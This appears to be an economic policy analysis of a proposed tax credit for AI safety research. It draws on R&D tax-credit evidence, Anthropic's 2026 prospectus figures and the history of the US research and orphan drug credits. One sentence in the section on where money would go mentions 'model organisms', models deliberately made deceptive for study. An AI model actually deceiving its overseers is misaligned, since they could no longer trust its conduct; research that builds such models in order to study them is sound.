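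Britain provided a cleaner test in 2008, when it let larger firms claim its generous research relief for small and medium-sized companies. *Effectiveness of Fiscal Incentives for R&D* (Guceri and Liu, 2019) compared companies that became eligible with bigger ones that did not, and estimated an elasticity of about 1.6. *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2016) studied the same reform by comparing companies just below the new asset limit with companies just above it, which should be nearly identical apart from the relief. It estimated an elasticity of about 2.6, and calculated that British business research would have been around 10 percent lower in 2006–11 without the tax relief.

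The published version, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), concentrates on patents. The tax relief raised patenting for up to seven years, and companies working on similar technologies also innovated more. The estimates rule out an elasticity of patenting below 2 at the 5 percent significance level. The patent results matter because economists have long worried that companies relabel existing projects or add only poor ones (American Economic Association, *Innovation output*, 2023), and relabeling doesn't produce inventions.

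In 2004, Canada extended its refundable 35 percent credit to more spending by small private firms. *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe, 2020) found that the firms that benefited increased their research by an average of 17 percent.

### Why large firms respond less

The OECD's microBeRD project, which analyzes confidential company records across many countries, has generally found that small firms add more research per dollar of tax support than large firms, which may add less than a dollar. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference. The companies in which they found large effects were short of money, so the relief let them start projects they already considered worthwhile but could not pay for.

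That mechanism hardly applies to the leading AI developers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's October 2026 prospectus, reports that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, so a lack of money wouldn't keep it from funding a $10 million safety project. The companies in the British comparison had about €86 million in assets, roughly a thousandth as much.

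A 25 percent credit can still add projects that a rich company values at 75 to 100 cents per dollar of cost. Nobody outside the companies knows how many safety projects fall in that range. The country-level estimates from Bloom and his co-authors are probably a better guide than the British ones, since large firms do most of a country's business research. Their long-run elasticity of 1 seems reasonable, perhaps generous, for a large AI developer that can buy as much research as it wants.

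### What developers now spend on safety research

The most useful figure is the share of research computing that Anthropic put into safety, which was 6 percent in the sample week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of the work counted, which is close to what a safety credit would cover.

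Anthropic gave no dollar figure, and its draft prospectus does not disclose its spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the prospectus that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about $356 million, which gives a rough figure of $700 million a year.

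That estimate could be too high, since internal use includes more than AI research and one week may not represent a year. It could also be too low, because it leaves out researchers' pay, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls its shares conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing.

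Even if the true figure is half as large, the spending is far above the $40 million in Haykel's example. A 25 percent credit on $700 million would cost the government $175 million a year for one company.

Comparing companies is harder. Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other labs to publish similar measurements but acknowledges that labs have no standard method. A lab could raise its reported share by counting the training of a more obedient chatbot, or lower it by counting only research on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor such figures.

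OpenAI's 2023 promise to its superalignment team shows how a percentage can mislead when its base is unclear. Gan notes that the company pledged 20 percent of the computing it had secured up to then, spread over four years. If OpenAI's computing grew tenfold in that time, the whole pledge would equal only 2 percent of the new total. A reader who took it to mean a fifth of the company's computing each year would have overestimated it many times over, even if OpenAI had kept its word.

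#### Where the money would go

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. Of the 80 papers, 31 dealt with improving human feedback and 19 with interpretability that traces a model's inner workings. The companies published one paper on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study them, and none on risks from interactions between AI systems.

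The count of published papers is now more than two years old, and it is an imperfect guide to spending because a company may keep a technique secret if it has commercial value or if attackers could exploit it. Delaney and colleagues therefore also considered how reputation, regulation and making products more useful might motivate companies to do each kind of research. Human feedback, for example, makes products more useful. They expected little growth in companies' incentives to study model organisms, interacting AI systems, or designs that are safe from the outset.

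Most of a volume-based credit would follow this existing pattern, and a 25 percent discount would probably not be enough to revive research in the neglected areas. The elasticity could therefore be reasonably high overall but close to zero for the research that most needs a subsidy.

### Whether developers owe enough tax

A company gets the full value of a credit like the one in section 41 only if it owes enough tax. Anthropic has made a net loss every year since its founding in 2021, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so it probably won't owe tax for a long time.

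Most of that loss is an accounting entry. Anthropic raised money through notes that convert into shares, and when the company became more valuable, it had to record the notes as a larger obligation. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts that charge at $72.4 billion and the operating loss, meaning the loss from running the business, at only $693 million. The charge probably doesn't reduce taxable income, because Anthropic didn't spend the money.

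The company is also becoming profitable. It made a small operating profit in the second quarter, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. thezvi reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, which would mean an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion.

Past losses would still shelter much of this income. Anthropic's accumulated deficit is $132.9 billion, and without the revaluations it is about $20 billion. US companies can use old losses to cancel up to 80 percent of a later year's taxable income. If Anthropic had $20 billion of usable losses and earned $5 billion a year, it would pay tax on $1 billion a year for about five years. (Its losses for tax purposes could be quite different, partly because US companies had to spread their research deductions over several years from 2022.)

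In each of those years Anthropic would owe $210 million in tax, and credits could cover about three quarters of that, or $158 million. The general research credit alone would exceed this limit. If only half of Anthropic's roughly $12 billion a year of research computing qualified, an 8.2 percent credit on it would be worth about $490 million. Anthropic would therefore have to wait until a later year to use the safety credit.

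A tax credit is worth less to a company that has to wait to use it. thezvi mentions Anthropic debt that seems to trade at a yield of about 8.5 percent. At that rate, a $25 credit that Anthropic uses five years later is worth about $17 today, so a 25 percent credit would affect its decisions about as much as a 17 percent credit it could use immediately.

OpenAI looks further from paying tax. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, based on accounts that became public through a journalist, not an official filing. Mint says OpenAI's losses grew in 2026.

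Google and Meta earn large profits from advertising and could probably use the credit immediately, so a non-refundable credit would pay them sooner than it would pay OpenAI and Anthropic, for reasons unrelated to safety. Making the credit refundable would remove that difference, but Congress would then be sending money to a company that already has more than $130 billion in cash.

### Researchers, chips and AI agents

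More research spending doesn't always buy more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) pointed out that most research spending pays salaries and that the number of scientists grows slowly. Using US wage data, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research a policy buys might be 30 to 50 percent too high.

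AI safety seems more exposed to this problem than most fields because so few people work in it. Suppose developers employ 500 safety researchers at an average cost of $1 million, and a credit leads them to raise the budget to $600 million. If they can find only 20 more qualified people that year, the average cost rises to about $1.15 million, and a 20 percent larger budget pays for only 4 percent more researchers.

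The British patent results don't show whether a credit for AI safety research would raise researchers' pay. A few hundred mid-sized companies can each hire another engineer without changing engineers' pay nationwide, but a credit for frontier developers would go to the companies that already employ much of the field.

Goolsbee also found that higher pay hurts employers who receive no subsidy. Universities, independent testers and government institutes that test models would have to pay higher salaries but would get no credit to offset them. Some of the new research at the developers would be done by people who would otherwise have checked the developers' work.

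#### What AI agents change

The supply of researchers may become less of a limit as AI systems take over some of their work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

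In the July sample, safety work used about 12 percent of the computing for AI-driven research, twice its share of all research computing. If agents can run alignment experiments, a company can use a credit to do more research by renting more chips, so the subsidy no longer has to drive up salaries.

People still have to choose the questions and check the answers. The evidence on whether people or chips hold research back is incomplete. METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's research and saw no clear bottleneck. But according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the part of the report that analyzed possible bottlenecks.

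#### What a chip is worth elsewhere

Chips are scarce too. Anthropic says in its prospectus, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". The company treats its chips as one pool for all purposes and warns investors that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled people.

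As in the earlier example of a company with a fixed number of chips, using a chip for safety research then costs whatever the chip would have earned elsewhere. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers. After partner fees and marketing, each dollar of that spending brought in about $5.50. If the next dollar of chip time would earn the same, a 25-cent credit cuts the cost of using it for safety research from $5.50 to $5.25, or by less than 5 percent.

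That calculation probably exaggerates the problem because it uses the value of the average customer, and the next customer may be worth much less. It also reflects a shortage of computing capacity that could end. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of further computing, and Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Once it can order chips for safety teams in advance, the chips' rental price matters more, and so does the credit. But customers have so far used new capacity as fast as it arrived.

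### Tests the law already requires

A subsidy for tests that the law requires is mostly windfall, and some such requirements are already in place. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report on those assessments when they release a new frontier model.

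If 30 percent of a company's $700 million in safety spending went to legally required work, the government would pay it $52.5 million a year for that part and get almost no additional research in return. At an elasticity of 1 for the rest, the whole credit would produce about 76 cents of new research per dollar instead of $1. The windfall would grow as lawmakers required more safety work. A ten-year credit could end up paying mostly for compliance, even if it mostly supported voluntary research at first.

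Congress could exclude legally required tests from the credit. That would work for an audit on a fixed schedule but less well for a general duty to manage catastrophic risk, because a company could argue that nearly any experiment goes beyond what the law requires. Work that a company has voluntarily promised to do raises the same problem, and there is no legal text to compare it against. Anthropic has already said that it will admit outside evaluators, so a credit covering their costs would also be a windfall.

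Regulation can also make a credit more useful. A company required to test for dangerous capabilities may find weaknesses it doesn't know how to fix, and a subsidy could then lead it to study them. Delaney and colleagues treat regulation as one of the reasons companies do safety research.

### A high and a low estimate

The two estimates below both start from the rough figure of $700 million a year and use an elasticity of 1. Both assume that the developer can use the credit at once and that the law requires none of the research. They differ only in whether they assume the developer can get more chips for safety research at the price it currently pays.

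| | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What a chip used for safety costs the company | Its rental price | What customers would have paid |
| Fall in that cost with a 25% credit | 25% | 4.5% |
| Safety research with the credit | $933 million | $733 million |
| New research | $233 million | $33 million |
| Credit paid | $233 million | $183 million |
| New research per dollar of credit | $1.00 | $0.18 |

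The racing example with the $10 billion prize falls inside this range. The companies in it could buy all the computing they wanted, and a 25 percent credit produced about 80 cents of new safety computing per dollar.

The other problems would lower both figures. If Goolsbee's correction applies to safety researchers, the $1.00 falls to roughly 67 to 77 cents of real research. Legal requirements and a long wait to use the credit would reduce it further. The figure would be well above $1.00 only if a developer responded like a mid-sized British company short of cash.

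The low estimate looks more accurate for Anthropic in the first two or three years, because the company says it is short of chips and has already committed much of its future capacity. The high estimate becomes more plausible later in a ten-year credit, if chip supply catches up with demand. Paying the credit only on spending above a base amount could raise both estimates by reducing the windfall, if Congress set the base well.

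At the low estimate, the government would spend about $5.50 for each new dollar of research. The $183 million that this one developer collected would fund the 60 grants of Britain's Alignment Project about five times over. Some of those projects would have found money elsewhere, but the grants would buy as little new research per dollar as the credit only if more than four fifths of them went to such projects.

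## Crediting all safety spending or only the increase

An incremental credit can avoid much of what a volume-based credit pays companies for research they would have done anyway. *Tax Policy* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a company that would spend $1,000 on research without a credit and another $100 with a 20 percent credit. A volume-based credit costs the government $220, while an incremental one with a base of exactly $1,000 costs $20. The government could keep the $200 difference or use some of it to offer a higher rate.

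Lawmakers usually set the base from a company's past spending. This creates a problem, because a company that spends more this year may face a higher base next year. The US research credit has used three bases since 1981, each with a different flaw.

### The 1981 credit

According to Tassey (2007), the credit was a response to a growing view that companies were neglecting long-term, high-risk research. It paid 25 percent of a company's qualified spending above its average for the previous three years.

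Suppose a company above its base spends one more dollar. It earns 25 cents now, but its average for each of the next three years rises by 33.3 cents, which costs it 8.3 cents of credit each year. If the company discounts future money at 10 percent a year, meaning that it values $1.10 next year the same as $1 today, then

net incentive = 25 − 8.33/1.1 − 8.33/1.1² − 8.33/1.1³ ≈ 4.3 cents

A company that didn't discount the future would gain nothing, because the three later losses add up to exactly 25 cents.

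Some companies would have lost money by doing more research. A company below its base this year that expected to exceed it later earned no credit on an extra dollar of research and lost about 21 cents in later credits. The law also set the base at no less than half of current spending, so a company spending more than double its past average earned only 12.5 cents on an extra dollar. If its growth then slowed, it lost the same 21 cents, for a net loss of about 8 cents. Hall (1993), in *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s*, found large negative credit rates for rapidly growing firms.

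Early studies of the credit found little effect. Hall reports that Eisner, Albert and Sullivan (1984) studied 592 companies from 1980 to 1982 and found no reliable evidence that the credit raised total research spending. Altshuler (1988) used a Treasury sample of about 5,000 corporations and calculated that the average incentive in 1981 was 1.3 percent, or 2.3 percent when companies with more research counted for more. Rao cites the same work as showing that the average effective rate from 1981 to 1984 was less than a tenth of the law's 25 percent rate.

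GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* (1989) estimated that the credit produced $1 billion to $2.5 billion of extra research between 1981 and 1985 and cost $7 billion in revenue. GAO assumed that research spending responds only weakly to price, whereas Hall estimated an elasticity of about 1 and concluded that the credit added more to research spending than it cost in revenue. Both found the incentive small, and Hall estimated it at about 4 percent for most of the 1980s, close to the 4.3 cents above.

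### The fixed base of 1989

GAO suggested replacing the moving average with a fixed base that grew with the economy. Congress adopted a version of this in late 1989, tying the base to each company's sales. The base became the company's 1984–88 ratio of research to sales, capped at 16 percent, multiplied by its average sales over the previous four years. *Fixing the Research Credit*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that this rewards companies for increasing their research relative to their sales. The rate was 20 percent, and a company above its base kept the whole incentive because new research no longer raised its later base.

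But the ratio became outdated. By 1996, according to Cox (1996), companies whose ratio of research to sales had doubled since the mid-1980s had only half the incentive of companies with smaller increases. This was because the minimum base was still half of current spending, so each extra dollar they spent raised the base by 50 cents and only the other 50 cents earned credit.

GAO's 2009 review shows how much an inaccurate base matters. In its example, a company would spend $10 million on research anyway and is considering another $1 million. The credit is worth 13 percent after the adjustment to the company's research deduction, at the 35 percent corporate tax rate of the time.

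| Base | Credit on the $10 million planned | Credit on the extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| $10.6 million | $0 | $52,000 |
| $12 million | $0 | $0 |
| $1 million, with no minimum base | $1,170,000 | $130,000 |
| Half of current spending (the minimum base) | $650,000 | $65,000 |

A base that is too low wastes public money, and one that is too high removes the incentive. The minimum base in the last row limits the waste but also halves the incentive. For a company that is always at the minimum, a 20 percent incremental credit is the same as a 10 percent volume-based one. GAO found that about 71 percent of claimants were at the minimum in 2005, and that more than half of the credit they received was a windfall.

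By the 2000s, many companies also no longer had good records from the mid-1980s base years, and they argued with the Internal Revenue Service over what they had spent then.

### Today's simplified credit

In 2006 Congress added the simplified credit described earlier, which again calculates the base from recent spending but sets it at only half of the average for the previous three years. Its rate was 12 percent until a 2008 law raised it to 14 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). A company that did no research in any one of the previous three years earns a credit of 6 percent of all its current research spending.

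An extra dollar of research spending now earns 14 cents in credit but raises the base by 16.7 cents in each of the next three years, which reduces the credit by 2.3 cents a year. At a 10 percent discount rate, the net incentive is about 8 cents. That is nearly twice the incentive of the 1981 credit, despite a much lower rate, because the base counts only half of past spending. The windfall is also larger, since a company with flat spending earns credit on half of its research without doing anything new.

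In GAO's simulation, which used the tax records of large claimants, adding the simplified credit cut their average incentive from about 7.4–8.3 percent to 5.6–6.3 percent and raised the cost to the government by 17 to 29 percent. But it helped companies whose spending had been below their old base and who had no incentive.

GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing the regular credit and adding a minimum base to the simplified credit, equal to half of a company's current spending. In most of its simulations with only the simplified credit, the minimum base cut the cost by 1.5 to 18 percent while keeping the average incentive the same. A base of 75 or 100 percent of the three-year average would have given many more companies a negative incentive. Congress made the research credit permanent in 2015 without adopting GAO's advice, and the Congressional Research Service's *Research Tax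 Credit* (2016) still reported complaints about uneven and inadequate incentives.

### What other countries chose

Mohnen and Lokshin (2009) count 12 OECD countries with research tax incentives in 1996 and 21 in 2008, and report that most rewarded all research spending rather than only the increase. A table in testimony to the Senate Finance Committee (2011) lists volume-based credits in Australia, Canada, France, Norway, Brazil, China and India in 2009. Japan, Korea, Portugal and Spain combined volume-based and incremental credits, and only the United States relied on an incremental credit alone.

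The American experience suggests why a government might prefer a volume-based credit. Companies can see how much credit an extra dollar of spending will earn, spending more now doesn't shrink their later credits, and tax officials don't have to check old records. But *Fiscal Incentives for Business R&D* warns that volume-based incentives can be very expensive and their cost hard to predict, and it suggests incremental incentives as a way to limit that cost. The simplified US credit has a low base, so it is closer to a volume-based credit than the 1981 credit was.

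### Two readings of the 2025 proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25 percent credit for companies that spend more on safety than they did the year before, a requirement the group calls a maintenance of effort provision. Legislators could interpret this to mean that only the increase earns the credit, or that any increase qualifies all of a company's safety spending. Haykel's example suggests the second interpretation.

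#### Only the excess earns credit

On the first reading, a company that spends one more dollar earns 25 cents of credit this year and loses 25 cents of credit next year. At a 10 percent discount rate, the net credit on that dollar is worth about 2.3 cents, roughly half the incentive of the 1981 credit.

The credit would also cost little if budgets grew slowly. Each year's credit is 25 percent of that year's increase in spending, so a company whose spending rises every year would collect 25 percent of its total increase over the credit's ten-year life. If its spending went from $40 million to $100 million, it would collect $15 million.

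Companies could collect more by moving spending between years. A company that spends $40 million every year gets nothing, but one that alternates between $30 million and $50 million collects $5 million every second year for the same amount of research. Companies can't easily hire and fire researchers to do this, but they could move purchases of computing power from December to January. Moving spending into the credit's last year would be especially attractive, because an extra dollar would earn the full 25 cents without raising the base for a later credit.

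For a company without taxable profits, even the 2.3 cents would disappear. If it couldn't use any credit for five years, the 25 cents it earned this year and the 25 cents it lost next year would affect its tax bill at the same time and cancel out. OpenAI and Anthropic might be in this position for years, unless Congress made the credit refundable.

#### Exceeding last year unlocks everything

On the second reading, a company that spends $40 million this year gets $10 million if it spent $39.9 million last year, but nothing if it spent $40.1 million. Economists call such a threshold a notch, a point where a small change in spending causes a jump in the subsidy.

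The notch would let some companies profit from wasting money. Suppose a company spent $40 million last year and plans to spend $32 million this year because a project has ended. If it spends slightly more than $8 million extra on useless work that qualifies, it gets a $10 million credit and comes out almost $2 million ahead. It could profit this way if it planned to spend any amount between $30 million and $40 million. It could also get the credit by relabeling slightly more than $8 million of its existing work as safety research.

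The notch also penalizes large one-off projects. Suppose a company spends about $40 million every year, with tiny increases to keep its $10 million credit. If it adds a $20 million project for one year, its credit rises by $5 million. The next year its spending returns to about $40 million, below the new threshold of $60 million, and it loses the whole $10 million. The credit has therefore made the project $5 million more expensive. A company would do better to add a little research each year and never cut back, even when a line of research has failed.

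Congress could soften the threshold by phasing the credit in, but the phase-in range would have to be wide. If the rate rose steadily from zero at $32 million to 25 percent at $40 million, each extra dollar in that range would still earn between $1.00 and $1.50 of credit. If the phase-in started at zero spending, an extra dollar would earn at most 50 cents.

The notch would never affect a developer whose safety budget grows every year, because its spending would always exceed the previous year's. For that company, the proposal works as a volume-based credit.

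### Why past spending is a poor base for fast-growing budgets

Spending at leading AI developers grows very quickly. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was higher than its revenue for the first half of the year. No developer has published safety budget figures covering many years, but if safety budgets grow anywhere near as fast, a base calculated from the previous one to three years will be far below current safety spending.

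The table below shows the credit that a company collects on each $100 of spending it had planned anyway. It compares four bases, using a 25 percent credit rate, a 10 percent discount rate and no minimum base.

| Base | Net worth of one more dollar | Credit per $100, budget growing 5% a year | Credit per $100, budget doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (volume-based) | 25.0¢ | $25.00 | $25.00 |
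| Half of three-year average | 14.6¢ | $13.65 | $21.35 |
| Three-year average | 4.3¢ | $2.31 | $17.71 |
| Last year's spending | 2.3¢ | $1.19 | $12.50 |

If the base is last year's spending, a company whose safety budget doubles every year earns credit on half of it. If the base is the average of the previous three years, the company earns credit on about 71 percent. But its incentive to spend more is as small as any other company's, because that incentive depends on the discount rate, not on how fast the budget grows.

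At an elasticity of 1, a credit for spending above last year's level would produce about $2.30 of new research for each $100 the company had planned to spend. If the company's budget grows by 5 percent a year, the government pays $1.19 and gets about $1.90 of new research per dollar. If the budget doubles, the government pays $12.50 and gets about 18 cents per dollar. A volume-based credit would buy about a dollar of new research per dollar in either case.

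There is a simple rule behind these figures. If *c* is the credit rate, *r* the company's discount rate and *g* its growth rate, then with last year's spending as the base

net worth of one more dollar = *c* × *r* ÷ (1 + *r*)

credit per dollar of planned spending = *c* × *g* ÷ (1 + *g*)

The two are equal when *g* equals *r*. A credit for spending above last year's level therefore gives better value than a volume-based credit only if the budget grows more slowly than the company's discount rate. The same holds if the base is a three-year average. General research spending at an established manufacturer may well meet that condition, but safety research at a frontier developer probably doesn't, so the 1981 design would suit it even less than it suited the companies of the 1980s.

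### Other ways to set the base

Congress could avoid the penalty on growth by using a base that the company's later safety spending barely affects. The example in the next table is a developer that spends $12 billion on research this year, including $700 million on safety, roughly the scale estimated earlier for Anthropic, and has doubled both amounts every year.

| Design of a 25% credit | Credit on the $700 million planned | Net worth of one more dollar |
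|---|---|---|
| All spending | $175 million | 25¢ |
| Spending above last year's | $87.5 million | 2.3¢ |
| Spending above the level of two years ago, permanently fixed | $131 million | 25¢ |
| Spending above 5% of all research | $25 million | 23.75¢ |
| All spending, up to $100 million | $25 million | 0¢ |

#### A fixed base

A base fixed at past spending keeps the full 25-cent incentive. But if this developer's safety budget doubles again next year, the base will cover only an eighth of it, and if that growth continues, the credit will be almost volume-based within a few years. Raising the base with the growth of the economy, as GAO suggested in 1989, would hardly slow this shift. Raising it with the company's sales would slow the shift more, but a developer whose sales grew faster than its research spending could then fall below the base and lose the incentive.

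Congress could update the base periodically, but companies that expected an update would again hold back spending that might raise it. GAO considered updating the base only for companies whose spending was far out of line with it, but found that companies near the threshold for an update would then have an extremely strong reason not to spend more.

The base year also has to be in the past, or companies could delay research to keep their base low. Few developers are likely to have good records of what they spent on safety in past years, so disputes like those over records from the 1980s could arise.

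A new company has no past spending from which to calculate a base. The regular research credit therefore assumes that a start-up's base is 3 percent of its sales for its first five years. AI developers spend far more than that on research, so they would soon be at the minimum base. Existing companies could also try to create new ones to get a lower base. Since 1981, Congress has treated companies under common control as a single taxpayer to stop a group from moving research to the member with the lowest base, and a safety credit would need the same rule.

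#### A share of all research

A base set at a share of the company's total research grows with the company and does not depend on past years. In the example, the developer gets $25 million for work it had already planned, a seventh of what a volume-based credit would pay for that work. The incentive to do more safety research is almost as strong as under the volume-based credit. An extra dollar of it earns slightly less than 25 cents because it also adds 5 cents to the base.

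Another advantage of this base is that it slightly discourages capability research. Each extra dollar of capability research raises the base by 5 cents, which reduces the company's credit by 1.25 cents. As described earlier, companies may respond to cheaper safety research by doing more capability research, and the smaller credit would make that response slightly less profitable. A charge of about 1 percent wouldn't stop a capabilities race, but none of the other designs in the table charges for capability research.

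The share is hard to choose. A rival that also spends $12 billion on research but only $360 million of it on safety would have to add more than $240 million before it earned anything, so the credit would not support a modest expansion at the company that neglects safety most. Congress could instead use each company's own past share, but that would give the lowest base to the companies that had done the least and would again require the old records.

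Officials would have to agree on how much a company spends on AI research in total, as well as on safety research. Google does a lot of research that has nothing to do with AI, and counting it would set the company's base so high that its safety spending couldn't exceed it. A developer could also report less capability research to lower its base, though it would then lose some of its general research credit. Labs don't yet have a standard way of measuring how much of their research is on AI or on safety, so a credit of this kind would probably need a year or two of reporting before it started to pay.

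#### A cap

A cap on how much spending a company can claim sets a maximum cost, but it removes the incentive for any company already above the limit. In GAO's illustration, a company that would spend $1,000 anyway has its credit capped at $80, so it collects the $80 and does no extra research.

In the table, a credit capped at $100 million of spending costs $25 million and gives the developer no reason to spend more. But a small developer that spends $10 million on safety would still get 25 cents for each extra dollar. A capped credit would therefore work best for small firms, which the OECD has generally found to respond more strongly. Congress could exclude large developers and save the $25 million that each would otherwise collect without increasing its safety spending.

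## What the orphan drug credit shows

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 created the orphan drug credit, which subsidizes research on rare diseases more heavily than other research. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel cite it as a precedent for AI safety. According to Narotzki, their 2025 draft presents the credit as the answer to a similar market failure, in which useful research wasn't profitable for the companies that could do it.

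A drug costs about as much to develop for ten thousand patients as for ten million, so companies neglected small markets. US regulators had approved only 36 drugs for rare diseases by 1982, according to *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006). They approved 274 between 2006 and 2015, according to *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019). The tax credit probably caused only part of the increase, because the Orphan Drug Act created several incentives at once and drug research was growing anyway.

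### How the credit works

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale, also decides which ones count as orphan drugs. The company must show that the disease affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, or that US sales won't recover the drug's costs. Once the FDA designates the drug, the company can claim a tax credit on what it spends on human trials until approval.

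The 1983 law had only the second test. Companies found it difficult and expensive to prove that a drug would lose money, and they hardly responded to the new incentives. Congress added the limit of 200,000 patients in 1984. Bagley and colleagues quote a government inspector's description of it as "an arbitrary ceiling" based on the number of people with narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. (By the early 1990s multiple sclerosis had outgrown the limit.)

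The credit was 50 percent through 2017 and has been 25 percent since. The table shows what a $100 trial costs a profitable company after tax under each version. As with the general credit, the deduction shrinks by the amount of the credit. The corporate tax rate also fell from 35 to 21 percent in 2018.

| | Until 2017 | Since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | $50.00 | $25.00 |
| Tax saved by deducting the rest | $17.50 | $15.75 |
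| Cost of the trial to the company | $32.50 | $59.25 |
| Cost of the same trial without the credit | $65.00 | $79.00 |

For seven years after approving a company's drug, the FDA also can't approve another company's version of it for the same disease. The Act offers research grants and advice on designing trials, and companies don't pay the usual fee when they apply for approval.

The credit helps pay for trials whether or not the drug is approved, while the exclusive sales period rewards only approved drugs. According to *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States*, about 18 percent of the designations made between 1983 and 2000 led to an approved drug.

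### What happened to drug trials

Yin counted the new clinical trials begun each year from 1981 to 1994 for diseases listed by the National Organization for Rare Disorders, a patient group. He compared 1,023 diseases that stayed below 200,000 patients with 148 that stayed above. Drugs for the second group as a whole didn't qualify, so their trials give an idea of what the industry would have done without the Act.

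| Average number of new trials a year | 1981–83 | 1984–94 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases | 11 | 72 | 6.4 times |
| Other uncommon diseases | 19 | 70 | 3.6 times |

Much of the increase was not caused by the Act. Some of it may only reflect growth in the trade directory that Yin used for his counts, which got longer every year until 1991. If trials for rare diseases had only kept pace with other trials, there would have been about 41 a year instead of 72. Yin's statistical version of this comparison gives a slightly smaller effect, a 68 percent increase.

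On that estimate, about 60 of every 100 rare-disease trials would have happened without the Act, and companies could claim the credit on those too. If all the trials cost the same and the credit caused the whole increase, each dollar of credit produced about 81 cents of new trial spending, and the elasticity was about 0.75. At the same elasticity, a 25 percent credit would produce about 77 cents of new research spending per dollar, toward the upper end of the range given earlier for a large AI developer.

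The drug industry's estimate is lower. A 2015 Ernst & Young report, produced with the biotechnology trade group BIO, concluded that 67 orphan drugs, or 33 percent, would probably not exist without the credit, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. BIO wanted to defend the credit, yet the report implies that companies would have developed two thirds of the drugs anyway. If a third of subsidized spending was new, a 50 percent credit bought about 67 cents of new research per dollar of credit.

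New trials for rare diseases nearly tripled relative to the comparison group in the credit's first three years, but the increase was less than half as large after that. Yin thinks companies first tested drugs they had already discovered and shelved as unprofitable. AI developers may have shelved safety projects too, in which case a new credit would look most effective in its first few years.

Yin (2008), *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, found that the increase lasted for the more common of the rare diseases, while the rarest got only a one-time addition to the stock of drugs. Yin's explanation is that a tax credit lowers a company's costs but doesn't raise its revenue, so it does little when a drug has very few buyers. The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than it sounds, because only nine diseases in his earlier paper had between 100,000 and 200,000 patients.

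There is little sign that the credit mattered much to the wealthy drug companies in Arbel's argument. *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline* (Yang, 2022) cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that the credit equaled 0.3 percent of drug research spending in the early 1990s, though smaller firms may have received a disproportionate share. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that some companies chose drugs to fit the diseases they already specialized in, regardless of the Orphan Drug Act. Small firms, by contrast, may value the credit but lack the income to use it.

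### Splitting common diseases

A company whose drug treats a common disease can qualify by seeking approval for only a small group of patients. Titan Pharmaceuticals obtained orphan status for Spheramine, a treatment for late-stage Parkinson's disease, although Parkinson's as a whole is too common to qualify. Doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug to other patients too. Yin uses this case to show what the rules allow, but offers no evidence that Titan planned to profit from those other patients.

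By June 2003 the FDA had made 1,228 orphan designations, and 286 of them, or 23 percent, were for rare subdivisions of common diseases. Some subdivisions make medical sense, since patients with a particular gene may need a different drug. Yin therefore looked for patterns that better medicine wouldn't explain:

- Six diseases, including AIDS, grew past 200,000 patients during his study. New trials for each disease as a whole then fell by about 30 percent, while trials for rare subdivisions of it nearly quadrupled.
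- After the Act passed, companies increased trials for subdivisions far more in diseases just above the limit than in diseases with over 500,000 patients.
- Doctors prescribed drugs approved for a rare part of a common disease about four times as often as other orphan drugs with equally small approved markets.
- Those drugs were also 32 percent less likely to contain a new active ingredient.

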